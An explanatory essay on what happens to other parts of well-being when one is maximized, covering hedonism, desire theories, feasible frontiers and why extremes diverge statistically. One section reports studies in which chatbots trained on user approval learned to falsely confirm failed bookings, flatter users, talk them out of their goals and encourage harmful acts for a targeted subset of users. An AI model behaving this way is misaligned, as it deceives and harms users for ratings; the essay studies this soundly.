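# Maximizing one part of well-being: whether the others stop improving or get worse

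## The question and the ideas needed to state it

In philosophy, well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. It is usually thought to consist of pleasure, satisfied desires, or things like friendship, knowledge and achievement. Each of these is a *welfare good*, something people take to make a person's own life go better. In most lives, the welfare goods rise and fall together. It is much less clear what happens to the others when someone maximizes one. They might stop improving, or they might get worse, because all of them draw on the same money, time and attention.

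Suppose Joan, a nurse, moved three years ago to a town where she knew nobody, and joined a choir. Her evenings are now more enjoyable, she has the day shifts she wanted, and three people from the choir would come if she rang them at midnight. Pleasure, satisfied desire and friendship have all increased, and each has probably helped the others. Joan now decides to go by pleasure alone, and spends every free hour on whatever she would enjoy most. Pleasure has become her *target*, the good she maximizes. Friendship has become an *omitted good*, one that matters but is not part of the target. Do her friendships only stop improving, or does she start to lose them?

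Joan's first three years are typical, as far as questionnaires can show. In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) compared measures of pleasure, life satisfaction, desire fulfilment, eudaimonia (flourishing in roughly Aristotle's sense) and other objective goods. No measure of desire fulfilment existed, so they built one. All the measures correlated highly, but most of the correlations were well below 1 even after correction for measurement error, so a person can be high on one good and middling on another.

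### Three accounts of what makes a life go well

Whether losing a friendship makes Joan's life worse depends partly on what well-being is. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) sorts theories of well-being into three groups, and philosophers have mostly kept this classification.

*Hedonism* is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. The standard reason for being a hedonist, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives near the start of its case for the view, is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit me except in so far as I enjoy it. On this view, Joan's friends are good for her because of the enjoyment they bring and the misery they spare her. If she could drop them and still have a greater balance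 of pleasure over pain across her whole life, losing them would not make her worse off.

*Desire-satisfaction theory* is the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Much of its appeal comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience she likes for the rest of her life, without her knowing that she is plugged in. Someone who wants to write a great novel would not get what she wants from the machine, only the experience of writing one. In a more everyday example from Parfit, I strongly want not to be deceived, and people are deceiving me. On this kind of theory, my life is going worse even if I never find out. Economists had a more practical reason to think in terms of desires, because they cannot observe pleasure directly, but people's choices give some evidence of what they prefer.

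*Objective-list theory* is the view that certain things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. John Rawls's famous example of the grass-counter pushes people towards such a list. She is a gifted mathematician who knows all the options open to her and most wants to spend her life counting blades of grass. If her life seems to lack something, it cannot be the satisfaction of her desires. Some people conclude that counting grass really is best for her, and further argument tends not to settle the disagreement.

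Parfit suggested instead that the value of a whole may not be the sum of the values of its parts, and that what is good for someone may be to have knowledge, love and the rest *while* strongly wanting them. Pleasure in many other kinds of things would then have no value, and neither would love or knowledge without any pleasure. If that is right, someone who doubles her pleasure but gives up everything else has done much worse than adding up her gains and losses would suggest.

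We can ask what happens to the goods before settling any of this. Whether Joan's friendships decline is a factual question, and a hedonist and an objective-list theorist can agree on the answer while disagreeing about how much it matters.

### The feasible set and its frontier

Economists have a simple picture for goods that compete. In CORE Econ's *The feasible set*, part of an economics textbook, a man called Karim earns €30 an hour and cares about two things, spending money and free time. If he keeps *t* hours of the day free, he works the other 24 − *t*, and the most he can spend is

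$$c = 30(24 - t).$$

On a graph with free time on the horizontal axis and money on the vertical axis, the equation is a straight line that slopes down from 8 free hours and €480 to 24 free hours and €0. Karim can choose any point on or under the line. These points make up his *feasible set*, all the combinations of goods that the available resources allow. He cannot have 12 free hours and €450, which is above the line, because 12 hours of work earn only €360.

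The line is the *frontier*, also called the Pareto frontier. It consists of the feasible combinations from which Karim cannot raise one good without lowering another. Below the line, he can raise one without lowering the other. For example, with 18 free hours and €70 of spending, he works six hours and earns €180, so he could spend another €110 without giving up any free time. Once he reaches the line, spending another €30 requires giving up an hour of free time.

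The amount of free time given up for each extra dollar can change along the frontier. The textbook's other character, Marina, writes short stories and is most productive in her first hours each morning. When she works two hours a day, a little more work pays at a rate of about $43 an hour. At eight hours a day the rate has dropped to about $19, so each extra dollar takes more than twice as much free time as it did at two hours. Someone who maximizes income from Marina's position therefore gives up more free time per extra dollar as her working day gets longer.

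Let *A* be the target and *B* some other good. We can describe the relation between them by how we expect *B* to change when we raise *A* a little.

- If *B* does not change, the goods show *decoupling*. Further gains in the target do nothing for the other good, and nothing against it.
- If *B* falls, there is a *trade-off*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an everyday case, a highly paid job many miles from one's friends and family.
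- If *B* rises because more of *A* makes it easier to obtain or more productive, there is *complementarity*. Joan in a good mood is better company, and so makes friends more easily.

The sign can change as *A* increases. Pleasure and friendship were complements for Joan when she was lonely and had free evenings, but that is weak evidence that they will still be complements once her evenings are full.

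Goods trade off at the frontier by definition, since the frontier is the set of points where raising one good means lowering another. No survey or experiment could show otherwise. But people tend to infer too much from this definition. With three or more goods, a gain in pleasure at the frontier has to lower at least one other good, but the rest can rise. Joan might get more pleasure and more friendship by giving up evenings she used to spend studying.

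There are two substantive questions. The first is what happens to the other goods on the way to the frontier, while one good can still increase without reducing another. The second is how much of the other goods remains when the target reaches its maximum, which depends heavily on the shape of the feasible set. If Karim maximizes money, he ends at the far end of his line, with sixteen hours of work and the least free time on his graph. Joan's situation could be different. Suppose she has ten free hours a week, and her pleasure scores 4 if she spends none of them with friends, 7 if she spends three, 8 if she spends five and 6 if she spends eight (the figures are invented). Of these options, five hours with friends gives her the most pleasure. Maximizing pleasure would therefore increase her time with friends if she had been spending three hours with them, and reduce it only to five if she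 had been spending eight.

### Three levels for judging a fall

"Friendship declined" can mean at least three things. Friendship may have dropped below its *peak*, the highest level it reached. It may have dropped below its *starting level*, where it stood when the maximizing began. Or it may have dropped to its *lower bound*, the lowest level possible. Friendship can decline in one of these senses but not another, as a few invented histories show. In each, friendship is scored from 0 upwards, and the three numbers are its start, peak and end.

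| Friendship over time | Below its peak? | Below its starting level? | At its lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5, 6, 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5, 6, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 3, 0 | yes | no | yes |

The top two histories end at the same level of friendship, which is twice what one person began with and less than what the other began with. In the bottom row, friendship is as low as it can go, but no lower than it was at the start.

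The same care is needed for a total over several goods. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a case with two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can go below 0. Resources limit them by the condition

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20,$$

and the overall value of a state is simply *x* + *y*. Now maximize happiness alone. The end point is about 4.25 of happiness and 0 of beauty, a total of 4.25. For someone who began with 3 of each, a total of 6, that is a clear loss. For someone who began with 2 of each, a total of 4, it is a small gain.

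One route for the second person is to raise happiness first and leave beauty alone for as long as she can. She reaches 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, which uses up the budget exactly (16 + 4 = 20), and her total rises from 4 to 6 without anything getting worse. Gaining the last quarter-point of happiness then takes beauty from 2 to 0, and her total falls to 4.25. She ends above her starting total but well below her peak, with beauty at its lower bound, so a person could truthfully call the episode an improvement or a disaster.

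Neth takes this model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which introduced it to study machines with incomplete objectives. The paper proves that, under a shared budget of this kind, a maximizer that settles at a final state leaves every omitted good at its lower bound. This result concerns one of the three levels and does not settle whether the total ends below where it began, as the example of the person who started with 2 of each shows.

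Sometimes people want to know whether things have dropped below some tolerable minimum, rather than how they compare with any of the three levels. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines failure that way. It sets a threshold, η, and calls a target η-catastrophic if optimizing for it without limit brings the expected level of what really matters to η or lower, whatever the starting probabilities and optimization method. If η is the lowest possible level, the target is simply called catastrophic. In Neth's example, maximizing happiness fails at a threshold of 5 but not at 4, from either starting point.

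### Choosing a life and changing one

A person can maximize pleasure in two quite different ways. She can pick the most pleasant of many existing lives, or she can change the conditions of one life until it is as pleasant as possible.

Cross and colleagues give a formula that fits the first of these well, although they use it for an agent that optimizes the whole world. Each possible state *x* has an initial probability *p*(*x*) and a score *g*(*x*), and a number *k* stands for how hard the optimizer pushes. The new probability of the state is

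$$\frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

Pressure (*k*) shifts probability from low-scoring states to high-scoring ones without changing the states themselves. Suppose there are three lives, equally likely at *k* = 0, with pleasure at 1, 2 and 3 and friendship at 2, 4 and 3. Expected friendship is 3 at *k* = 0, rises to about 3.15 at *k* = 1, and is back to about 3 by *k* = 10, when nearly all the probability is on the most pleasant life. It rises and falls even though the level of friendship in each life stays the same.

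The result of choosing among available lives depends on a statistical fact, how the goods are distributed across those lives. This is why the happiest person in a town is seldom also the one with the most friends, even where happiness and friendship go together. The result of changing a life depends on causal facts, such as how many hours there are, what uses them up, and which goods help bring about others. The optimization in Neth's example is of this second kind, a process that moves the state of the world from one point to another.

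The correlation between two traits across a population is poor evidence of whether one trades off against the other within an individual. Beckerman, de Roij and colleagues (2013), in *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites*, explain this with a Y-shaped model from the study of life histories. An animal takes in resources (the stem) and divides them between two traits (the arms), so whatever goes to one trait is unavailable to the other. But if some animals take in far more than others, and all of them divide it in much the same way, the two traits correlate *positively* across the population. The correlation is negative only when the animals differ more in how they divide their resources than in how much they have.

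Suppose Joan has twenty free hours a week and spends ten with friends and ten painting. A colleague with a second job has six free hours and spends three on each. Comparing the two, the person who paints more also spends more time with friends. But if Joan paints for two more hours a week, she has to take them from her time with friends or from something outside her free time.

Experiments can distinguish the two. *Effects of variation in resource acquisition* reports an experiment on burying beetles, whose young feed on a carcass their mother acquires. Mothers with small carcasses faced a trade-off in which having more offspring meant having smaller ones. Mothers with large carcasses, of 23 to 28 grams, showed no such pattern. Families on small carcasses always ate the whole carcass, while those on large ones often left some, which suggests that the well-supplied mothers were not at their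 frontier. *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* concludes from such problems that only experiments can expose these trade-offs beyond doubt.

*The optimum level of well-being* (2007) used large surveys and data that followed people over time. It found that the happiest people do best in close relationships and volunteer work, while slightly less happy people do best in income, education and political participation. This is useful for choosing among existing lives by how happy they are, but it doesn't show whether making a particular person happier would lower their income.

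## Which goods each theory of well-being leaves out of its target

When Joan decided to choose by pleasure alone, she adopted the hedonist's target. She could instead have tried to get as much as possible of what she wants, or of everything on an objective list. Each choice would have put different goods at risk.

Pleasure is the narrowest of these targets. It leaves out friendship and everything else that isn't an experience. People who value such things for their own sake will count them as omitted goods, while a hedonist will say that nothing of value is missing.

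How narrow hedonism's target is depends on what pleasure is. Parfit borrows the example of Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric and confused. If pleasure is a kind of sensation, Freud chose the less pleasant state. Parfit prefers what he calls Preference-Hedonism, which says that one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. This version includes Freud's ability to think clearly in the target, but still leaves out everything that makes no difference to his state of mind.

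A desire target is much wider because it includes whatever the person wants, such as pleasure, friends or the recovery of a stranger. Parfit thought the simplest version was too wide. If I meet someone with an apparently fatal disease, strongly want him to be cured, and never learn that he was, it is hard to believe that his cure made my life go better. Parfit therefore suggested counting only desires about one's own life. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that this excludes too much, such as a devoted fan's desire that her team win. Both versions leave out any good the person doesn't want for its own sake, so friendship is no longer part of Joan's target once she stops caring about it.

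Objective lists usually include pleasure. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Aristotle held that an account of the good life should lack nothing, so a list of only friendship and pleasure fails by its own standard if knowledge also makes people better off. Adding the missing good fixes the omission, but it doesn't correct wrong weights. Someone with both pleasure and friendship on her list could still lose her friends if she counts an evening's enjoyment for ten times what it is worth.

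### Pleasure without contact with reality

Nozick's experience machine is an extreme case of reaching the pleasure target. With good enough programming, no life could be more pleasant than its user's, but her friends there don't exist and she is wrong about where she is. Nozick objected that the machine "limits us to a man-made reality". The loss would be smaller if users shared a virtual world where they could talk to each other and make real choices, because their friendships might then be real.

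Hedonists have a good explanation of why most people would recoil from the machine even if hedonism were true. Pleasure tends to come to people who aren't aiming at it, because someone who keeps checking whether she is enjoying a card game can't get absorbed in it. People who believe that games, books and friends are valuable in themselves probably get more pleasure from them. A hedonist therefore has reason to want people to hold this belief, and anyone who holds it will reject the machine.

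This weakens the objection without giving anyone a reason to plug in. It also suggests that a sensible hedonist would keep most of the omitted goods in ordinary life, as means to pleasure. The machine removes that reason to keep them by supplying the pleasure directly, and more ordinary sources of easy pleasure could partly remove it too.

### Satisfying desires by changing them

Desire theorists can easily reject the experience machine, but their target has a different weakness. A desire is satisfied when the world matches it, and we can make the two match by changing either the world or the desire.

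Parfit calls a desire theory *summative* if it adds up all of a person's desires, counting satisfied ones as positive and frustrated ones as negative, in proportion to their strength. If desire *i* has strength *s*ᵢ, and *f*ᵢ is +1 when it is satisfied and −1 when it is not, the total is

$$S = \sum_i s_i f_i.$$

Suppose Joan wants to keep her friends (strength 8, satisfied), to exhibit her paintings (strength 6, frustrated) and to have quiet Sundays (strength 2, satisfied). Her total is 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. She could raise it in several ways:

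- She exhibits her paintings, and the total rises to 16.
- She stops wanting to exhibit, and it rises to 10.
- She comes to want, just as strongly, to finish a paint-by-numbers kit instead, and finishes it. The total is 16.
- She goes on wanting to exhibit, but acquires a desire of strength 12 that the pictures in her hall hang straight, and straightens them. The total is 16 again.

Only the first of these options involves an exhibition. Dropping frustrated desires can't raise Joan's score above 10, the combined strength of the desires she has already satisfied, but creating new desires has no such limit. If she instead measured the *share* of her desires that she satisfied, dropping the frustrated one would give her a perfect score.

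Heathwood imagines a much larger change of this kind. A billionaire offers you a new city, circle of friends and career. None of these appeals to you now, and you could never go back. The offer includes a pill that would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing what you left. Your present life is fine but has some disappointments, and the new life would satisfy far more of the desires you would have in it.

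The new life is bad by your present desires, but better than your current life by the desires you would have after taking the pill. Heathwood uses the later desires because the alternative has the strange result that the new life would be worse than the old one if you turned it down, but better if you took it. Heathwood therefore accepts that the new life is better for you, but would still refuse it and doesn't think refusing is irrational. You would lose all your current friends but might end up with just as many, so whether friendship has declined depends on whether we count friends in general or these particular friends.

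### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit's own example changes a single desire. He injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. You have ample supplies, so you always do. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of your days as you do now.

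If the morning desire has strength 10 and your daily wish not to be an addict has strength 3 (the numbers are invented), each day adds 10 − 3 = 7 to your total, or 2,555 a year. Parfit designed the example so that your pleasure, friendships and work don't change. It is therefore a nearly pure case of decoupling, in which the target rises without limit and the other goods stay the same. Real addictions tend to take up people's time and money and harm their health, so they involve trade-offs.

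On a summative theory I have done you a favour. Parfit thinks this is implausible, and desire theorists have several ways to avoid it.

They could count a desire only if the person endorses it, and so ignore any desire she would prefer not to have. Parfit shows that this requirement fails as it stands. Someone in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state, but would also prefer not to have this desire, since if she didn't mind the state it wouldn't be painful. If we ignore her desire, we have to say that great pain can't be bad for her.

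Parfit's solution is to count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or about a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict, and you formed that preference with the morning cravings in mind, so they don't count again. Heathwood doubts that anyone can distinguish global desires from others, because even the hope of becoming a philosopher isn't about one's whole life, and a morning's injection is also a part of life that you could consider as a whole.

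People can also form global desires in ignorance. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a young man raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what the other lives are like. Some theorists therefore count only *informed* desires, the ones a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts.

All of these replies deal with Parfit's addict, who regrets the addiction, but they don't help with someone who has lost that regret. They test the craving against another of the person's attitudes, and someone could alter that attitude too. Suppose a second drug makes you glad to be an addict, in full knowledge of what addiction involves. You now endorse your craving, your global preference is for the life you have, and learning more facts wouldn't change your mind. We could insist on the preferences you had before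 either drug, but that brings back the problem of which desires to use in judging the billionaire's offer.

Heathwood's more radical objection is that the example may be impossible. You strongly want the injection, and you still want it while you know it is happening, so it is hard to see how you could get no pleasure from it. Parfit himself holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injections are pleasant after all, your addiction resembles a harmless craving for morning coffee, and I may have done you some good.

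Psychologists distinguish "wanting" from "liking", and in one recent experiment about 23% of participants came to want a chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, they became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. The warmer versions had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

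This differs from Parfit's drug because participants still enjoyed the conversations somewhat. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Heathwood could also reply that missing a conversation when it ends is different from wanting it while it is happening. Still, the results make it more plausible that a product could strengthen a desire without giving its users more pleasure or better health.

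### When the target is user approval

Companies that build chatbots face the same problem in practice. They rarely find out whether users got what they wanted, but they can count thumbs-up clicks and train a language model to get more of them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts in four kinds of setting: therapy-like talk, booking travel, advice about risky actions, and political questions. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, for instance, it began to encourage users who wanted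 to return to drugs or violence.

In the booking setting, the user asked for a ticket, but the booking software failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it raised doubts about whether they should travel at all. Williams and colleagues then had a second model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model now steered users away from booking, getting approval by weakening their desire for a ticket.

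The researchers also made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of the simulated users reward harmful replies. The model still learned to recognise these users from what they had revealed about themselves, and behaved normally with everyone else. Making safety data up to 75% of the training set did little to prevent the harm. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often barely changed, so a developer relying on them could have missed the problem.

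None of the users were real, and Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble. The experiment is good evidence that approval can be raised in these ways, but little evidence of how often ordinary products do it. More recent work with real users provides some evidence on that question.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can add to messages. They tested three versions on the public, with at least a million prompts each. Compared with a version without this training, putting moderate weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7%, and heavy weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores from a separate model fell by 4% and 16%, respectively, even though hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated in general. People often leave a heart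 as they say goodbye, and the version trained with heavy weight on hearts began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations.

A thumbs-up or a heart differs from a satisfied desire. A user may give one for other reasons, such as politeness at the end of a chat. It also depends on what the user believes, so someone with a false booking confirmation may be delighted and give a thumbs-up even though she doesn't have the flight she wanted. Users also give this feedback early, often before they can know how things will turn out.

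Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found the last two differences in ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. They also did so more often than usual when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. They did so much less often than usual when they had acted on Claude's words in a way that didn't fit their own values, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases by the user's regret, so we should expect low ratings there. The contrast is still informative, because people who don't discover a mistake have no reason to withdraw their approval.

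Flattery works in a similar way. In experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated flattering replies as higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more, even though these replies made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was off. Within days, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the model was validating people's doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks the user ratings were probably one of several causes.

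Training on approval doesn't always have this effect, and the result seems to depend heavily on what else is in the target. Sharma and colleagues also used a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and had it pick the best of up to 32 candidates. Picking from more candidates didn't change the share of replies that took decisions out of users' hands by much.

| Target | Goods omitted | Goods kept only as means |
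|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Friendship, knowledge, achievement and contact with reality, as goods in themselves | Any of these that bring pleasure |
| Total desire satisfaction | Whatever the person doesn't want, or no longer wants | Things she wants only for what they lead to, such as money |
| An objective list that includes pleasure | Any good missing from the list | Things off the list that help to obtain what is on it |
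| User approval | Whether the user got what she wanted, and whether what she believes is true | Help and honesty, where users notice and reward them |

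## Why the highest scorer on one good is rarely the highest on another

The happiest person in a town probably has more friends than most people there, but is unlikely to have the most. When two goods are imperfectly correlated, the person with the most of one usually doesn't have the most of the other, even if neither good affects the other. So this pattern doesn't show that being very happy reduces how many friends someone has.

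In *Why the tails come apart* (2014), Gregory Lewis notes that height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. Yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. Similarly, the best tennis players serve very fast, but other people hit the fastest serves on record. One possible reason is that strength in one area can come at the expense of another. Very tall players may be less agile, and someone who practises only her serve may neglect the rest of her game. Lewis guesses that hidden trade-offs like these are common, but they probably don't explain every case, because the pattern turns up almost everywhere. For example, the tallest people aren't the heaviest, and the smartest parents don't have the smartest children.

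### The ellipse and the other factors

Lewis's more general explanation uses a graph in which each person in town is a dot, with pleasure on the horizontal axis and friendship on the vertical axis. If the two goods are correlated, the dots form a tilted ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. Even a narrow ellipse is rounded at its top right end, so the dot furthest to the right (the person with the most pleasure) is a little lower than the highest dot (the person with the most friendship). In a small group with a very strong correlation, there may be too few dots to fill in the rounded end, and one person can easily have the most of both.

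A commenter on the essay, candide iii, objected that the ellipse only restates the observation as a picture. I think that's right, and that the real explanation is Lewis's other one, about contributing factors.

Suppose wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally and are unrelated to each other. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), and around 500 people are 3 above. Both groups are average in conscientiousness as a whole, so the smarter group is richer on average. But we should expect the most conscientious of the ten to be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the most conscientious of the 500 to be about 3 above. Adding the two factors gives about 5.5 for the richest person in the smarter group and about 6 for the richest person in the other. The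 richest person overall is therefore probably not one of the ten smartest, even though intelligence never reduces anyone's wealth in this example.

Pleasure and friendship could work in much the same way. A cheerful temperament helps with both, but good health may do more for pleasure, and living on the same street for decades may do more for friendship. The happiest person in town probably has nearly everything that contributes to pleasure, but we have no reason to expect her to be as lucky in the things that contribute only to friendship.

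### How much of the other good to expect

We can make this precise if both goods follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. Then

$$B = \rho A + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where *Z* stands for everything that affects *B* and is unrelated to *A*, and is also a standard normal variable. For people whose level of *A* is *a*, the average of *Z* is zero, so

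$$E[B \mid A = a] = \rho a, \qquad \mathrm{SD}[B \mid A = a] = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

If pleasure and friendship are strongly correlated (*ρ* = 0.8) and someone's pleasure is 4 standard deviations above average, we should expect her friendship to be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 standard deviations above average, give or take √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. She has about a 9% chance of being at least as exceptional in friendship as in pleasure, and about a one in twenty million chance of having less friendship than the average person.

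Her friendship is therefore less extreme than her pleasure, but still very high. It is also higher than we would expect if she had less pleasure, since the figure is 2.4 for someone at 3 and 1.6 for someone at 2. The gap between the goods grows, from 0.4 to 0.8 as pleasure goes from 2 to 4, but only because friendship rises more slowly. Imperfect correlation by itself never makes the other good fall. With normal variables it doesn't even make it level off unless *ρ* is zero, in which case the goods are decoupled from the start. (Distributions with more extreme values than the bell curve can behave differently.)

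Lewis states the same rule geometrically, treating each variable as an arrow and the correlation as the cosine of the angle between them. At sixty degrees the correlation is 0.5, so someone 4 standard deviations above the mean on one variable is on average 2 above it on the other. The essay calls this quantity "R-square", but the arithmetic uses the correlation itself. R-square would be 0.25, the share of the variance that a correlation of 0.5 accounts for.

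The rule also applies to choosing among existing lives. Suppose Joan could swap her life for the most pleasant of ten lives drawn at random. Its pleasure would average about 1.5, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* by the online writer Gwern, so at *ρ* = 0.8 its friendship would average about 1.2. With a hundred lives to choose from, the averages would be about 2.5 and 2.0. Selecting harder for pleasure gets her more friendship, although she also falls further short of the most friendship she could have had. In the earlier example of three lives, selecting harder for pleasure eventually lowered friendship because the relation between the goods wasn't a straight line, and the life with the most friendship had only middling pleasure.

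If imperfect correlation between normal variables is the only reason the top scorers differ, the *average* level of the other good should be higher among the happiest people than among the slightly less happy. *The optimum level of well-being* found the opposite for income, so that result needs further explanation, such as a real downside of being very happy or a quirk in how people answer surveys.

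### Why double winners become rare

For someone at level *a* to be equally high on *B*, her other factors have to make up the difference between *ρa* and *a*. At *ρ* = 0.8, this requires *Z* to be at least *a*/3, so the requirement rises from one standard deviation for someone at 3 to two for someone at 6.

In the limit, the chance of being equally extreme on both goods drops to zero:

$$\lim_{u\to\infty} P(B > u \mid A > u) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } \rho < 1.$$

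Statisticians call this asymptotic independence, and *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012) traces its history. Geffroy published a sufficient condition for it in 1958. Sibuya then found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and observed that normal variables meet it at any correlation below 1 (*Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, 1960). In a large enough sample, we can therefore learn almost nothing about the highest level of *B* from the highest level of *A*. Engelke, Kabluchko and Schlather (2012) describe the exception, in which the correlation approaches 1 as the sample grows.

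"Large enough" can mean enormous, however. These are the chances at *ρ* = 0.8:

| How exceptional someone is on *A* | Chance that she is equally exceptional on *B* | Chance if the goods were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 38% | 1% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.0001% |

Even at the one-in-a-million level, someone exceptional on *A* is far more likely than a random person to be exceptional on *B*. Lysenko, Roy and Waeber also found slow convergence when they simulated a skewed variant of the normal distribution.

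Even in a fairly small group, the same person is unlikely to score highest on both goods unless the two are strongly correlated. With two people, the chance that one scores higher on both is 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π, or two in three at a correlation of 0.5. Gwern simulated larger groups and found that an even chance of one person scoring highest on both requires a correlation of about 0.80 in a group of a dozen and 0.91 in a group of a hundred. Most of the correlations that Margolis and colleagues found between kinds of well-being were well below 1, so we should expect different people to score highest on different kinds in any sizeable town.

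An exception can occur when the top scores on both goods are unusually high. *Large Deviations of Bivariate Gaussian Extrema* (van der Hofstad and Honnappa, 2019) works out when one person is likely to have both top scores and when two different people are. At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.8, its formula implies that in very large groups, one person probably has both if each score is more than about 6% above its typical level. One person that extreme on both goods is then more likely than two people who are each that extreme on one.

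Pleasure can still be a good guide to friendship. Lewis points out that a player of 6 feet 11 inches is still a better bet than one of 6 feet 4 inches if height is all you know. Gwern warns about selection procedures that favour candidates who are top on several traits, because the best all-round candidate is rarely top on even one.

### When the frontier is made of different people

So far the two goods have been positively related, even at the extremes. We can make the relation negative just by changing which people we look at. Here are seven invented members of Joan's choir. One person *dominates* another if she has at least as much of both goods and more of at least one.

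| | Pleasure | Friendship | Does anyone dominate her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Bea | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 | yes |
| Dina | 5 | 4 | yes |
| Eve | 6 | 8 | no |
| Fay | 8 | 7 | no |
| Gwen | 9 | 5 | no |

The correlation between pleasure and friendship is about 0.7 across all seven people. But among Eve, Fay and Gwen, it is about −0.9, and more pleasure always comes with less friendship.

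In any group of people whom nobody dominates, someone with more pleasure than another member must have less friendship, because otherwise she would dominate that member. This follows only from the rule for choosing the group, so it would hold even if the scores were random.

Gwen never had 7 points of friendship to lose, but a researcher who interviewed only Eve, Fay and Gwen might conclude that gaining the last bit of pleasure means losing two points of friendship. Perhaps Gwen has always been a little shy, and would still have 5 points of friendship if she enjoyed herself less. When Karim is on his frontier, he can choose any point along it, and having more money does mean having less free time. The choir's frontier consists of three different people, and Fay and Gwen may be unable to reach each other's positions on it.

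Less strict ways of choosing people can have the same effect. Suppose pleasure and friendship are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population. Among the 1% of people with the highest total of the two, the correlation is about −0.55, because someone with moderate friendship can get into this group only if her pleasure is exceptional, and vice versa. If the correlation in the population is 0.8, the correlation in the top 1% is close to zero, at about −0.07.

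Statisticians call this Berkson's bias, after the physician and statistician who described it in 1946. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) explains that two diseases can be unrelated in general but strongly related among patients hospitalized with a symptom that either could cause, because a patient who doesn't have one must have the other. The selection needn't involve causes. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) gives an example using the digits of π and e. We can choose a set of places where, whenever one number's digit is 1, the other's is 0, even though neither number can influence the other.

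Researchers are currently debating evidence from a review by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, which covers 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, composers, Olympic athletes and chess players. In chess and sport, the best young performers and the best adults were nearly 90% different people. Across the highest adult levels, people with better peak performance had tended to do worse when young, though early success generally predicts later success among young and less elite performers. Güllich and colleagues think this difference calls for new explanations of how people reach the top.

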